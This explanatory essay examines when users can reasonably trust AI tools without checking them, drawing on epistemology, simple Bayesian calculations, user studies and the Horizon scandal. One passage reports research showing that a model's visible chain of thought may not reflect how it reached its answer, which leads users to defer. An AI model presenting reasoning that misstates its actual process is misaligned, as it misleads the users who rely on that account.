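People can also trust a tool too little, a problem known as algorithm aversion. As Hidalgo explains, people in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments tended to favour the machine if they knew only how well its forecasts had done overall, but were more likely to avoid it if they also saw it make mistakes. The same record can therefore raise or lower trust depending on whether users see an average or individual cases.

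### The driver and the fuel gauge

A user who never checks anything can still build up what looks like a long record of success. Philosophers have studied this kind of reasoning in a simpler case, which Jonathan Vogel introduced in 2000 and which Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, restates. Roxanne learns how much petrol she has from the gauge in her car. The gauge is in fact reliable, but she has never found out whether it is and has no evidence either way. Each day she reasons like this:

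1. The gauge reads "full".
2. So the tank is full.
3. So the gauge read "full" when the tank was full, and was right.

After many days, she concludes that the gauge has been right every time and must be reliable. But she has learned nothing about its reliability, because she relied on the gauge itself to know how much fuel was in the tank. If it had been stuck on "full" since she bought the car, its record would have looked just as good to her. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning "bootstrapping".

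Titelbaum describes what she does as a "no-lose" investigation, meaning one that could support the gauge's reliability but could never count against it.

A clerk can do the same with an invoice tool. The tool reads an amount as 12,000 euros, and the clerk enters that figure in the accounts. At the end of the month, the tool's figures match the accounts on all 200 invoices. The match doesn't show that the tool read the invoices correctly, because the accounts only repeat what it read. The test of the attrition models in Ma and colleagues' exercise had the same fault, since the agent scored its predictions against labels it had made up.

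Few people would defend Roxanne's conclusion, but it is hard to say which step is wrong. Vogel used the case against reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process. The gauge is reliable, Roxanne can see the dial, and generalizing from many instances is usually reliable. Reliabilism therefore seems to imply that she can know the gauge works without ever testing it. The version of the theory in *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity* also requires that she have no reason to doubt her belief, but this doesn't help because she has no such reason.

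One possible answer is to reject step 2 of her reasoning. *The Problem of Easy Knowledge* discusses a principle that the philosopher Stewart Cohen considered: a source can give someone knowledge only if they know that the source is reliable. On this principle, Roxanne doesn't know that the tank is full, so she can't use that as evidence that the gauge is reliable.

But the principle may rule out too much. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* presents William Alston's argument that people can't show that their most basic sources of belief, such as perception and memory, are reliable without relying on them. To test their eyesight, for example, people have to look at something. If people shouldn't trust a source until they know it is reliable, it is hard to see how they could start trusting any source.

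Jonathan Weisberg proposed rejecting this type of reasoning altogether, for reasons unrelated to reliabilism. Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, reply that this goes too far, and that some fairly modest restrictions from an older debate in the philosophy of science can block the objection to reliabilism. Becker (2013), in *Why reliabilism does not permit easy knowledge*, thinks the objection depends on too crude an idea of what "reliable" means.

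Lay users of AI can test a tool without settling this philosophical question. Alston's difficulty concerns sources that people can't check without relying on them, but people can check a fuel gauge or an invoice tool independently. Roxanne could add a known amount of petrol and see how far the needle moves, and the clerk could look at the paper invoice. Because a tool could fail such a check, passing it would give them a reason to trust the tool.

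### What ten good results are worth

Unlike Roxanne, most users can spot some wrong outputs because the errors are obvious. A clerk would question an electricity bill for 12 million euros, for example. A run of outputs that looked all right is therefore some evidence in a tool's favour. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more often a good tool produces such outputs than a poor one.

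Suppose the clerk thinks it equally likely that a new tool is good or poor. A good tool gives a satisfying output 95% of the time, and a poor one does so 90% of the time, because most of its mistakes look fine. Each satisfying output multiplies the odds that the tool is good by 95/90, or about 1.06. After ten in a row, the odds have gone from 1 to 1 to

(95/90)¹⁰ ≈ 1.72 to 1.

The probability that the tool is good is now 1.72/2.72, or about 63%. Ten successes and no failures have given the clerk only slightly more reason to trust the tool.

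Now suppose the clerk compares each output with the paper invoice. A good tool is correct 95% of the time and a poor one 60%. Each correct output multiplies the odds that the tool is good by 95/60, and ten in a row multiply them by about 99. The probability that the tool is good rises to about 99%.

| Good results in a row | If they only looked satisfying | If the clerk found them correct |
|---|---|---|
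| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 51% | 61% |
| 5 | 57% | 91% |
| 10 | 63% | 99% |

Reaching 99% without checking would take about 85 satisfying outputs in a row. Even a good tool has only about a 1.3% chance of producing that many, since it gives an unsatisfying output one time in 20.

Checking also helps the clerk respond better to mistakes. If the clerk checked the ten outputs and found nine correct and one wrong, the probability that the tool is good would still be about 89%. If the clerk only noticed that nine looked fine and one didn't, the probability would be about 45%, lower than at the start. The clerk might then give up a good tool because of one odd-looking output.

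The result depends partly on the clerk's initial belief about the tool. Someone who started with a 10% chance that the tool was good would reach about 92% after ten correct outputs, but only about 16% after ten satisfying ones. People with different first impressions will therefore mostly agree after a few checks, but may keep disagreeing for a long time without them. This could be one reason colleagues who use the same tool every day still differ over whether to trust it.

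The calculation assumes that the ten outputs are independent tests. Ten invoices from the same supplier with the same layout are closer to one test, because a tool that can read one of them can probably read the rest. Success on them is little evidence of how the tool would handle a handwritten receipt. The calculation also assumes that there are only two kinds of tool, but real tools vary more than that, and one that is right 95% of the time may still not be good enough for the firm.

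### Twenty mistakes that nobody sees

Some tools sort cases by whether they need attention, and the user usually looks at only one of the two groups. Suppose a firm gets 1,000 expense claims, of which 50 are wrong. A tool flags 40 for a clerk to examine, and 30 of those turn out to be wrong.

| | Claim is wrong | Claim is right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags it | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Tool lets it through | 20 | 940 | 960 |
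| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The clerk checks every flag against the receipts and finds that 75% of them were justified. This is much better evidence than Roxanne's. But the clerk never sees the 20 wrong claims that the tool missed, which are 40% of all wrong claims. The firm pays them, and the employees who submitted them have no reason to object, so the errors don't affect the tool's record.

The clerk would also have seen the same 40 flags, 30 of them justified, if the tool had let through 200 wrong claims. A more cautious tool might look better to the clerk but miss more wrong claims. If it flagged only the four most obviously wrong claims, such as a hotel bill for the year 2062, the clerk would find every flag justified, but 46 wrong claims would go through.

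The overall accuracy figure doesn't solve the problem, because when one kind of case is rare, a tool can be very accurate overall and still miss many of the cases the firm bought it to find. The tool classifies 970 of the 1,000 claims correctly, so its maker can truthfully advertise 97% accuracy. But a tool that never flagged anything would still be 95% accurate, because 950 of the claims are honest.

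The tool can still be useful. It finds 30 wrong claims and causes ten unnecessary enquiries, and the clerk has to read only 40 claims instead of 1,000. This is a clear improvement if the firm used to pay every claim without looking. But if the clerk used to read all of them and catch 45 of the 50 wrong ones, checking has become less accurate, and the firm may or may not think the time saved is worth it. To find out whether the tool is an improvement, someone would have to check some of the claims it let through.

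### Applicants the firm never hired

The firm could still check the 960 claims that nobody examined, because it has the receipts. In other kinds of decision, the missing results never exist. *The Selective Labels Problem*, a paper on how to evaluate algorithms that predict what people will do, gives the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge releases that defendant. In machine learning, a "label" is the known outcome of a case, which is where the paper's title comes from.

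A bank has the same difficulty with loans. It discovers that it wrongly accepted some applicants when they don't repay, but it doesn't find out which of the people it refused would have repaid. A manager who judged a lending tool by its results would therefore miss its wrongful refusals.

A worthless hiring tool can still appear to give good results. Suppose 200 people apply for 20 jobs, the firm hires the 20 whom a tool ranks highest, and 16 of them (80%) do well. If 80% of all the applicants would have done well, the firm could have chosen at random and done about as well. If only 30% would have, the tool did much better than chance. The firm can't tell which is true, because it doesn't know how the other 180 applicants would have done.

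The problem also affects people who test a tool on past records before they buy it. For example, a judge might see two defendants with identical files, release the one who came to court with family and a job offer, and detain the one who came alone. If the released defendant returns for trial, the records will make people with such files look safe to release, although the judge relied on something that wasn't in the file. A tool that learned from those records might recommend releasing both.

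When different people decide similar cases, researchers can sometimes learn what would have happened under a different decision. A lenient judge releases some defendants whom a strict judge would have detained, so researchers can see what happened to them. A firm that uses one tool to rank every applicant has no such comparison. If the firm then retrains the tool on the people it hired, the training data will contain no evidence about good applicants of a kind that the tool always rejects.

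### Agreement instead of accuracy

*Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) found that people with no results to go on judge a tool partly by how often it agrees with them, as some of the advertising designers did with AdScoreAI.

In the first experiment, 301 American online workers predicted whether one person on a real speed date wanted to meet the other again. For each date, they saw 22 facts about the couple, such as their ages and how attractive the first person had found the other. After making a prediction, they saw a model's prediction and could change their own. Nobody told them which predictions were right.

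People tend to feel confident about the first 20 dates. Lu and Yin set up three models that each predicted 14 of the 20 correctly, but one matched most people's predictions on 8 dates, another on 14 and the third on all 20. The workers then judged ten harder dates, on which all three models gave identical predictions. Those who had seen more agreement earlier followed the model more, both when it was right and when it was wrong. They also thought it was more accurate, although the three models had done equally well.

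The models could be equally accurate because most people were confident but wrong about six of the first 20 dates. The model that always agreed with them made the same six mistakes. The model that agreed least got those six right but made six mistakes on dates that most people judged correctly. People trusted this model least, although it was the only one of the three that could have corrected all their shared errors.

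The workers' distrust was understandable, because the model contradicted them on 12 easy questions and they had no way to find out that they were wrong about half of those. Agreement is a good guide to accuracy for someone who is usually right. Suppose a user makes yes-or-no decisions and their mistakes are unrelated to the tool's. The table shows how often they would agree with a good tool, which is right 95% of the time, and a poor one, which is right 60% of the time.

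| How often the user is right | Agreement with the good tool | Agreement with the poor tool |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86% | 58% |
| 60% | 59% | 52% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

An experienced accountant could soon tell a more accurate tool from a less accurate one by comparing their decisions with her own. A newcomer who is right 60% of the time would need many more cases to notice a difference, and someone who is guessing would never notice one. The people who most need help with a task are therefore the least able to judge a tool in this way. Shared mistakes also make the comparison misleading. If an accountant and a tool both learned from the same flawed manual, they will agree on its errors, and she will take the agreement as a sign that both are right.

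Lu and Yin's third experiment, with 402 people, suggests that users also consider how sure they were of their own judgments. Confident disagreement with the model made people rely on it less, but only if they had mostly agreed with it on the dates they felt confident about. Lu and Yin think people may treat confident disagreements as obvious mistakes by the model. This finding is less secure than the first because they had to leave out about a quarter of the participants to make the groups comparable.

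A little information about accuracy changed how much people relied on a model. In the second experiment, 466 people learned after the first 20 dates that their model had been right either 50% or 80% of the time. From then on, people with the more accurate model relied on it more, and how often a model had agreed with them no longer had a clear effect on their reliance. People who knew their model was 80% accurate still considered it more competent if it had agreed with them often, but they did not follow it more.

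Later experiments have mostly supported the idea that people rely on agreement with an AI tool when they have nothing better to go on. Agreement made people more confident in their predictions only if they did not learn how the predictions had turned out. Telling people the outcomes of an AI's decisions also increased their trust and improved their performance more than explaining how the AI reached those decisions. But information about outcomes doesn't always replace people's earlier beliefs, as Biswas and colleagues found with people who used one AI system for several tasks.

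Lu and Yin also warn that people who rely on a single accuracy figure may ignore useful information in their own disagreements with a model. A clerk who has read that the expense tool is 97% accurate might dismiss a doubt about a claim it let through, even though checking the claim could reveal one of the 20 mistakes that nobody else will see.

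## Whether it can be reasonable to trust a tool without checking it

A clerk who compared every expense claim with its receipts would catch the tool's mistakes, but would also do all the work the firm bought the tool to save. People face the same problem with almost everything they use. Nickel (2011), in *Trust in Technological Systems*, points out that even a trained engineer can't know enough about most technologies to make a calculated choice about relying on them. Nickel adds that people might keep relying on technology even without justification, because the alternatives are unattractive. So being unable to check everything doesn't show that it is reasonable to leave a particular tool unchecked.

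Sometimes checking isn't worth the cost. Suppose checking a claim takes £1 of the clerk's time, and catching a wrong one saves the firm £50 on average. Checking then saves money only if more than 2% of the claims are wrong. The expense tool described earlier let through 960 claims, of which 20 (2.1%) were wrong, so the firm would spend £960 on checking to save £1,000. If only five were wrong, it would spend £960 to save £250, and the clerk would be right not to check. But the clerk can't tell which is the case unless somebody has checked some of the claims.

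### Putting a tool's reliability out of mind

In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, the philosopher Nguyen describes a kind of trust that consists in no longer asking whether a thing will work. An experienced climber concentrates on the climb and gives the rope no thought. A novice relies on the same rope just as much but keeps worrying about it, and so doesn't yet trust it. Nguyen trusts his online calendar in this way. He goes to the events it lists and assumes he is free when it shows nothing.

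On this account, people who trust something accept without deliberation that it will do its job and tend to dismiss doubts about it, though strong enough evidence can still change their minds. People can also question a thing in general while trusting it in each particular case. Nguyen imagines a memory researcher who studies how fallible memory is, yet never doubts her own memory of what she ate for breakfast. Similarly, some chatbot users may know that chatbots invent things and still accept the answer on the screen.

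Trusting a tool without checking it saves people's limited attention. Nguyen compares it to making a resolution, which settles a question so a person can think about something else. It also lets people act together quickly. He and his spouse keep a shopping list in a shared online document, and whoever is at the shop buys what is on it.

The danger comes from the same feature, because the attitude works by "removing checks". If an item gets onto the list by mistake, one of them will buy it. Nguyen borrows a distinction from Charles Perrow, who studied accidents in complex systems. In some organisations, each unit interprets what it receives before acting, while in others each unit acts on it directly. Acting directly is efficient but lets one failure set off the next. A firm whose invoice tool pays suppliers automatically is closer to the second kind than one where a clerk reads the amounts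 first.

Climbers' trust in their ropes is easier to justify than many users' trust in AI tools. Nguyen describes climbers who read that modern ropes don't break in normal use, then train by jumping off the wall repeatedly until falling bores them. They stop questioning the rope after they have tested it. The rope also doesn't change, apart from wear. Nguyen warns that Google Search can change without its users knowing. The supplier of an AI tool can likewise replace the model without changing the interface, so a clerk who tested the tool carefully in March may be using a different model in September.

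Nguyen doesn't claim that all such trust is reasonable. He counts it as trust when his toddler eats whatever he hands over, even though the toddler has no reason for doing so. He calls people "technologically gullible" if they build new technology into their thinking too eagerly, without considering what it might change.

### Trusting a machine or only relying on it

Many philosophers would say that the climber relies on the rope but doesn't trust it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* traces this view to Annette Baier, who argued in 1986 that trust can be betrayed, while reliance can only be disappointed. For example, a broken alarm clock disappoints its owner but doesn't betray them. Richard Holton draws the same contrast between people and machines. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* quotes Karen Jones, who wrote in 1996 that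 people can rely on machinery but can trust only "agents, natural or artificial", because only things with wills can have goodwill. Her wording would allow people to trust a future machine with a will of its own, but not an expense tool.

Nickel replies that people get angry with a car that won't start. If they had merely predicted that it would start, they ought to be puzzled instead. Similarly, someone who bet on heads has no reason to be angry with the coin for landing tails, but someone whose coin won't work in a vending machine may well be annoyed with it, because coins are supposed to work there. Nickel concludes that trust in an artifact includes feeling entitled to its performance. He argues that this is trust in the artifact itself, not just its manufacturer, because a driver relies on the ignition to fire, and no employee of the car company does that.

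Tallant (2019), in *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn't*, also argues that people really trust inanimate objects, and that this is a problem for the usual philosophical view. As the title suggests, whether they should is a separate question.

Anger at a car shows that the driver expected something of it, but that expectation could still be foolish. Nickel accepts this and sets out only to show that the attitude exists and makes sense. But he does think people have a default practical entitlement to rely on technology unless they have a specific reason to doubt it, because they could not otherwise pursue their normal interests. This argument is plausible for technology as a whole but less convincing for a tool the firm bought last month, since the clerk managed without it until then.

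The clerk has to decide whether to check a claim, whichever word describes their attitude to the tool. But the dispute brings out a reason for trust that machines can't provide. According to Jones's later work, a trustworthy person treats the fact that someone is counting on them to do something as a reason to do it. A colleague may read an invoice twice because the clerk has to leave early and is depending on them, but the invoice tool will process it the same way whoever is depending on it.

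### Believing what one is told

Chatbots answer in sentences, so using one feels like taking somebody's word for something. Philosophers have long argued about when it is reasonable to do so. *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony* (Graham, 2016) gives the example of a stranger who says that she grew up in Spokane. The listener has no evidence that she is trustworthy and none that she isn't. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid would say that the listener may believe her, while David Hume would say that the listener needs some evidence first.

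Tyler Burge agrees with Reid. Under Burge's Acceptance Principle, people are entitled to accept a claim they understand when someone presents it to them as true, unless they have stronger reasons not to.

Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, calls this kind of right a "charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". One argument for the right is that listeners generally can't confirm that a speaker is trustworthy, so without the right people could learn very little from others. Fricker agrees that nobody could confirm everything they have learned from other people, because children have to trust adults to acquire a language. But a listener needs only enough evidence about this speaker on this occasion, which can come from a record of statements the listener has confirmed independently.

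Fricker's demand may be easier to meet with a tool than with a person. A firm can test a tool on 200 old invoices with known correct amounts, while few colleagues would put up with such a test. But the evidence has to come from checking the tool's output. *In defence of gullibility* (Michaelian, 2010) draws on research into lie detection and concludes that listeners who monitor speakers for trustworthiness do no better than those who trust blindly. Someone who judges a chatbot by how confident it sounds probably does no better than someone who trusts it blindly, either.

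Burge's 1993 defence of default trust starts from the idea that an intelligible statement is a sign of a rational source. That was a safe assumption at the time, but language models now produce intelligible text too, and whether they are rational sources is at best disputed.

Burge also requires believing what we understand to be reliable in normal conditions. Graham takes these to be the conditions in which people evolved and learned to understand speech, namely conversation with other people. In Burge's theory, people can keep their entitlement to believe after conditions change, as long as they have no reason to think the conditions have changed. A user who believes something a chatbot made up might therefore be blameless, like someone fooled by an optical illusion. But that doesn't make the answer more likely to be true, and the defense doesn't cover users who know that chatbots make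 things up.

Graham accepts the Acceptance Principle but doubts Burge's view that it follows from the nature of reason. Speakers are usually sincere, are accountable for what they say, and share norms about when to say it. If these facts about human social life make people's statements reliable, it matters which of them also hold for a tool.

A sincere colleague admits to being unsure, but chatbots often give no sign that an answer is uncertain. This weakens the apparent case for trusting a tool because it has no motive to lie.

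Accountability is a weaker reason to trust a tool than to trust a person. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a common explanation of why people tell the truth is that those who get a reputation for lying lose the benefits of being trusted. A colleague who misleads the clerk also has to face them the next day. These consequences don't apply to a tool. Its maker can lose business, but only if customers discover the errors and can switch to a competitor.

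Shared norms carry over to a tool only when people enforce them on it. A driver can reasonably believe the display on a petrol pump because inspectors test pumps and can take action against a garage whose pumps give short measure. The driver is relying on a norm of honesty followed by the people around the pump rather than by the pump itself. Workers could reasonably trust an office chatbot in the same way if somebody tested its answers with similar care on the kind of work the office does.

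### Trust that comes before evidence

A more radical defence is that trust has to come before any assessment of trustworthiness. *Hinge trust* (Coliva, 2025) develops this idea from *On Certainty*, Ludwig Wittgenstein's notes on doubt and knowledge from 1949 to 1951. People need methods for testing claims, and they learn them by trusting parents, teachers, textbooks and their own senses. A child who doubted every word from the start could never learn what counts as evidence. Wittgenstein compared beliefs such as "the earth has existed for a very long time" to hinges, which must stay fixed for a door to turn.

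Coliva agrees with Nguyen that trust is unquestioning and that people can trust objects, but rejects his distinction between trusting an object and relying on it. In Coliva's view, someone who drives a faulty car because they have no other is knowingly running a risk, not trusting the car or relying on it. The same would be true of the participant in Ma and colleagues' exercise who felt uncomfortable asking AI to do the work but needed to.

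This defence doesn't help the accounts clerk much, because the clerk didn't need the tool to learn how to read an invoice or compare two numbers. Coliva also accepts that when the stakes are very high, it may be wise to neither trust nor distrust a person until we have established that they are reasonably trustworthy. It seems sensible to treat a new tool for payments or medical decisions the same way.

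Hinge trust describes a newcomer better. If an inexperienced advertising designer learns what a good advertisement is mainly from AdScoreAI's scores, they will later judge the tool by standards they got from it, so their judgment won't be an independent check. A pupil with a textbook starts out in much the same position, but other books and teachers can correct a bad textbook. People can give up even a hinge if it turns out to be false. Wittgenstein took it for granted that nobody had been to the Moon, a belief people gave up after the Moon landing. Similarly, the designer can check whether high-scoring advertisements perform well, as some colleagues did.

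### Relying on someone else's check

Most reasonable trust in technology depends on checks that other people have made. The philosopher John Hardwig called this "epistemic dependence" in a 1985 paper that Nguyen draws on. A patient relies on a doctor, who relies on published research, and the researchers relied on statisticians and on the engineers who built their instruments. No one person could know everything involved. It is sensible for a patient to take a well-tested drug without reading the trials, and it could be just as sensible for a clerk to trust a tool that others have tested well.

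Trusting a tool without checking it is reasonable only if somebody else has checked it. Suppose a clerk trusts a tool because the company supplied it. The finance director bought it because other firms use it, and those firms believed the supplier's brochure. Each has a reason that sounds respectable, but perhaps nobody has compared the tool's output with an invoice.

The check must also have covered cases like the user's and tested what matters to that user. Nickel quotes an engineering definition of reliability as the probability that an item will work without failure "under stated conditions for a stated period of time". The health-care algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied would have passed a test of how well it predicted costs, even though it failed to find the sickest patients.

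Finally, people who depend on the tool must be able to hear about its failures. Suppose a clerk thinks there is an 80% chance that a tool is sound and hears no complaints for a year. If the clerk would have heard about a serious fault nine times out of ten, the silence raises that chance to about 98%. If they would have heard about it only one time in ten, the chance rises to about 82%. Both figures assume that a sound tool draws no complaints. The clerk checks nothing in either case, but in the first they would probably have stopped trusting the tool if it had a serious fault.

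A firm can also make unchecked trust safer by limiting the damage a mistake can do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts parents who follow their teenager's car to make sure nothing goes wrong with parents who buy extra insurance. Only the first precaution seems incompatible with trust. In an office, a limit on the size of automatic payments works like the insurance. The tool doesn't need to be as accurate, because the limit caps the loss from each wrong payment.

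### Setting one's own judgment aside

Even with a well-tested tool, users have to decide what to do when they disagree with it. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) discusses an answer from the philosopher Linda Zagzebski. She argues that people may treat somebody as an authority if they rationally judge that the authority is more likely than they are to reach the right conclusion. Under the stricter "pre-emption thesis", the authority's view replaces a person's own weighing of the evidence instead of adding to it. For example, a patient would accept a doctor's diagnosis without averaging it with their own guess.

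Trusting a tool without checking it can be reasonable when the tool is much more accurate than the worker. Suppose a tool gets 95% of yes-or-no decisions right, a clerk gets 60% right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in 41% of cases, and the tool will be right in about 93% of those. A clerk who always follows the tool will be right 95% of the time, while one who overrules it in a randomly chosen quarter of the disagreements will be right about 86% of the time.

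But people often have a reason for disagreeing with a tool. If a supplier phoned this morning to cancel an invoice, the clerk knows something the tool could not have taken into account, and should act on it. Pre-emption makes most sense for evidence the tool has already used. Sensible deference might look like automation bias to an observer, because both involve following a tool against one's own opinion. Deference is sensible when the person has good evidence that the tool is more accurate than they are on such cases, and some idea of what information it had.

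Lack and colleagues fear that users defer to chatbots without such evidence. Many AI models now generate intermediate text, known as a chain of thought, before the final answer, and users often see this text or a summary of it. The text resembles a person's thinking, for instance when it states an assumption and then revises it. Studies that Lack and colleagues cite found that it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer.

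According to Lack and colleagues, human-like text makes the model seem capable of judging on someone's behalf. People defer to it when they also believe that it is more objective or more intelligent than they are. Seeming human is not enough, since people would not let just anyone calculate a dose of medicine. The visible reasoning then makes a doubtful answer look like expert judgment, and users let it replace their own. In a medical study they describe, some participants who saw an explanation that contradicted known facts responded that "the model must know something I don't".

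They argue their case without an experiment, and they acknowledge that showing a chain of thought doesn't necessarily increase deference. They still make a strong recommendation, which is to discourage people from asking models to give reasons for their outputs. This would have a drawback, because a stated reason can sometimes show a user what to check. For example, if a tool rejects an invoice as a duplicate and gives the date of the earlier payment, the clerk can look up that payment.

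Lack and colleagues offer two standards for when a tool deserves authority. The first is that users understand well enough what the technology does. For example, a researcher may let an AI tool summarise articles she has chosen if she knows that it doesn't verify them or find missing ones, and if she checks the summary against the originals. They also endorse a comparison with drugs, which doctors prescribe without always knowing how they work, because good trials show that they are effective. This second standard suits lay users better, because a clerk will probably never understand a neural network but can learn which kinds of invoice the tool was tested on and where it tends to fail.

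### The presumption that computers work

English criminal courts have also trusted machines by default. The Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who relied on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms. This left the courts with an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. The argument for this change was that computers were everywhere and proving that each one worked was a burden, which resembles the general defence of unchecked trust.

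In the same year, the Post Office began to install Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office often held the subpostmaster who ran the branch responsible. It prosecuted hundreds of subpostmasters for offences such as theft and false accounting. A defendant who blamed the computer needed evidence of a fault, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the technical records. Many subpostmasters recall helpline staff telling them that nobody else was having such problems.

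In December 2019, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had created false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and in 2024 Parliament passed an Act that quashed hundreds more.

The presumption resembles Burge's principle, because it lets a court accept a record unless there is a stronger reason not to. That is fair only if the court can learn of such reasons. Hundreds of similar complaints would have been strong evidence against Horizon, but each defendant had little more than their own word against the computer's figures. The Post Office also contributed to the wrongful convictions. The Court of Appeal criticised it for not investigating Horizon's reliability and not disclosing what it knew, and with proper disclosure some defendants could have rebutted the presumption.

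In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how the criminal courts should treat records that software produces. Requiring proof for every text message or phone record would bring back the old burden. One compromise would keep the presumption for routine records but require an organisation that relies on a complex system like Horizon to disclose the system's known faults and any complaints about it.

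## How often users check what an AI tool tells them

Surveys differ on how many people say they check AI output. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries, starting in November 2024. The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge* reports that 66% rely on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% are making mistakes in their work because of AI. Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025), in *Alignment Debt*, surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria, and 348 of them (about 85%) said they cross-check AI output against an outside source, most often Google.

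Both findings could be true of the same people. Someone who cross-checks one AI answer in ten and accepts the other nine without evaluating them would fit both. If the two percentages applied to a single group, at least 51% of its members would have to do both (66 + 85 − 100).

Neither figure measures the share of answers that people check, which matters more to a firm than the share of people who ever check. If every employee gets 20 answers a week and checks one, they can all truthfully say that they check answers, but 95% of the answers go unchecked.

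Survey respondents also have a reason to present themselves as careful, so the 66% is easier to believe than the 85%. But the Kenyan and Nigerian respondents may have been unusually careful, since they were mostly young, well-educated people recruited through social media and professional networks. Those who complained of wrong answers, misinformation or missing sources were more likely to check (91.5%) than those who didn't (80.8%). Noticing errors may have made them check more, or they may have noticed more errors because they checked.

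In the larger survey, 46% were willing to trust AI systems. Open Magazine's *In AI India Trusts* reports a figure of 76% for India, which fits the deference that Kapania and colleagues described there in 2022. If the 46% and the 66% who rely on AI output without checking it are shares of similar groups, at least a fifth of people rely on unchecked output from systems they are unwilling to trust. But the 66% may be a share only of people who use AI at work.

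### An HR tool that lists its sources

*AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* describes a technology company with more than 300,000 employees that was replacing its search system for human resources (HR) questions. When the new tool has enough material, it writes an answer and lists the HR documents it used, so employees should be able to check the answer easily by opening a link. The researchers surveyed 25 employees and interviewed ten. Of the 25 surveyed, 13 never or rarely opened the sources, and 12 did so sometimes or often.

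Twenty-five people are too few to show how often employees typically open sources, even in one company. Even with a random sample of that size, the true share who seldom do could be anywhere from about a third to 70%. This sample wasn't random, since nearly half the participants worked in Germany and most were professionals or specialists.

*AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* also warns against dividing the respondents into 13 who trust the tool and 12 who don't. Some employees didn't check the sources because the answer was enough for what they needed. Others checked the answer by different means, such as searching the old system, which was still running, or asking a colleague or HR. Some judged only whether the answer sounded plausible, which is a much weaker test.

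Nineteen of the 25 said they would rephrase the question when the tool gave a poor answer. Rephrasing may well produce a better answer, but it isn't an independent check, because the second answer comes from the same tool. And employees will rephrase only if they notice that something is wrong.

Opening the source also has limits. A user who reads the original HR article can see that the tool misread it, but not that the article is out of date, which the researchers mention as one cause of poor answers.

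Some evidence of behaviour comes from a record of 1,226 searches in the new tool over two weeks. An AI answer appeared in 343 of them, and users clicked on a result more often when it did. This can't be compared directly with the survey, which seems to point the other way, because the searches came from countries such as Egypt, the Netherlands and Saudi Arabia, while the survey respondents were mainly in Germany and the United States. A click also doesn't show whether the employee was checking the answer or just wanted the form it mentioned.

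The claim that employees trusted the tool because it belonged to the company rests largely on one interviewee, who worked on pay and HR tools. This person thought that colleagues "innately trust things internally" and were "trusting AI too much". This is plausible, but the interviewee was describing colleagues' trust rather than their own.

The AI tool's product owner made the most cautious statement in the interviews, saying, "I will not sell my house because of an AI answer." The product owner would also talk to managers, colleagues, friends and family before such a decision. But few HR questions matter that much, and the product owner knew far more about the tool than most employees, so the remark is weak evidence of how someone in another department treats an answer about travel expenses. The interviews as a whole may have a similar limitation, because six of the ten interviewees were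 on the project team.

The same product owner described warning users that they use AI at their own risk, and wondered how to get people to use a tool on those terms. An employee who plans unpaid leave around a wrong answer could lose money, even though the company chose the tool, wrote the articles and is much better placed to test both.

### A high rating for unchecked output

In *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) describe CoSLR, a tool they built for systematic literature reviews, in which researchers search for all the relevant studies on a question and combine their findings. CoSLR drafts the search, answers questions about the papers and writes a report. The user has to approve the search strategy, the choice of papers and the final report, but each approval takes only a single confirmation.

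In late 2025, 63 people, most of them researchers or students, tried the tool for about 15 minutes and then rated how much they trusted its summaries and reports "without additional human checking". Nineteen gave a low rating, 22 a middle one and 22 a high one.

The researchers decline to conclude that the last 22 would skip the checks. The rating measures an attitude, and some participants may have taken "additional" to mean checks beyond the three approvals the tool already requires. The researchers also did not measure how accurate the summaries were, so the 22 may have trusted the tool too much or about the right amount.

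The study shows why a compulsory approval step is weak evidence of checking, because the tool's records look the same whether a user compared every claim with the papers or approved the report without reading it. Participants who gave higher ratings also tended to expect the tool to save them more time, although the link was weak (a rank correlation of 0.30). One possible explanation is that people who plan to read all the papers anyway expect to save less time. Islam and colleagues suggest that both answers may instead reflect general enthusiasm for AI.

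### Trusting the tool but checking the answer

People can think highly of a tool and still check particular answers. In *Humans, AI, and Context*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 regular users of Merlin, a free phone app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. The interviews took place in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Most users thought the app was right nine or ten times out of ten. This was probably fair, because in 2016 one of the developers had put the app's accuracy at around 90% for good photographs.

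The users trusted the app partly because it came from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology, a respected centre for the study of birds. But many still checked its identifications. Some compared their own photograph with the app's reference pictures, feature by feature. If the app had recognised a song, they looked for the bird, and some asked more experienced birdwatchers. One never recorded a bird on the basis of its sound alone.

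They also focused their doubts on the answers most likely to be wrong. They believed the app more readily when it named a common local species than when it named a rare one. One was more sceptical of any result for a "little brown bird", a birdwatchers' term for the many small species that even experts find hard to tell apart.

But the rules only work for people who know which birds are rare and which are hard to identify. One user who knew little about birds said the app had been perfect as far as they knew, but added, "I don't know enough to know if it would be making mistakes." Another said that if they couldn't see the bird, they couldn't tell if the app was wrong. Newcomers could still ask an expert or compare photographs, but they found it harder to know what to look for.

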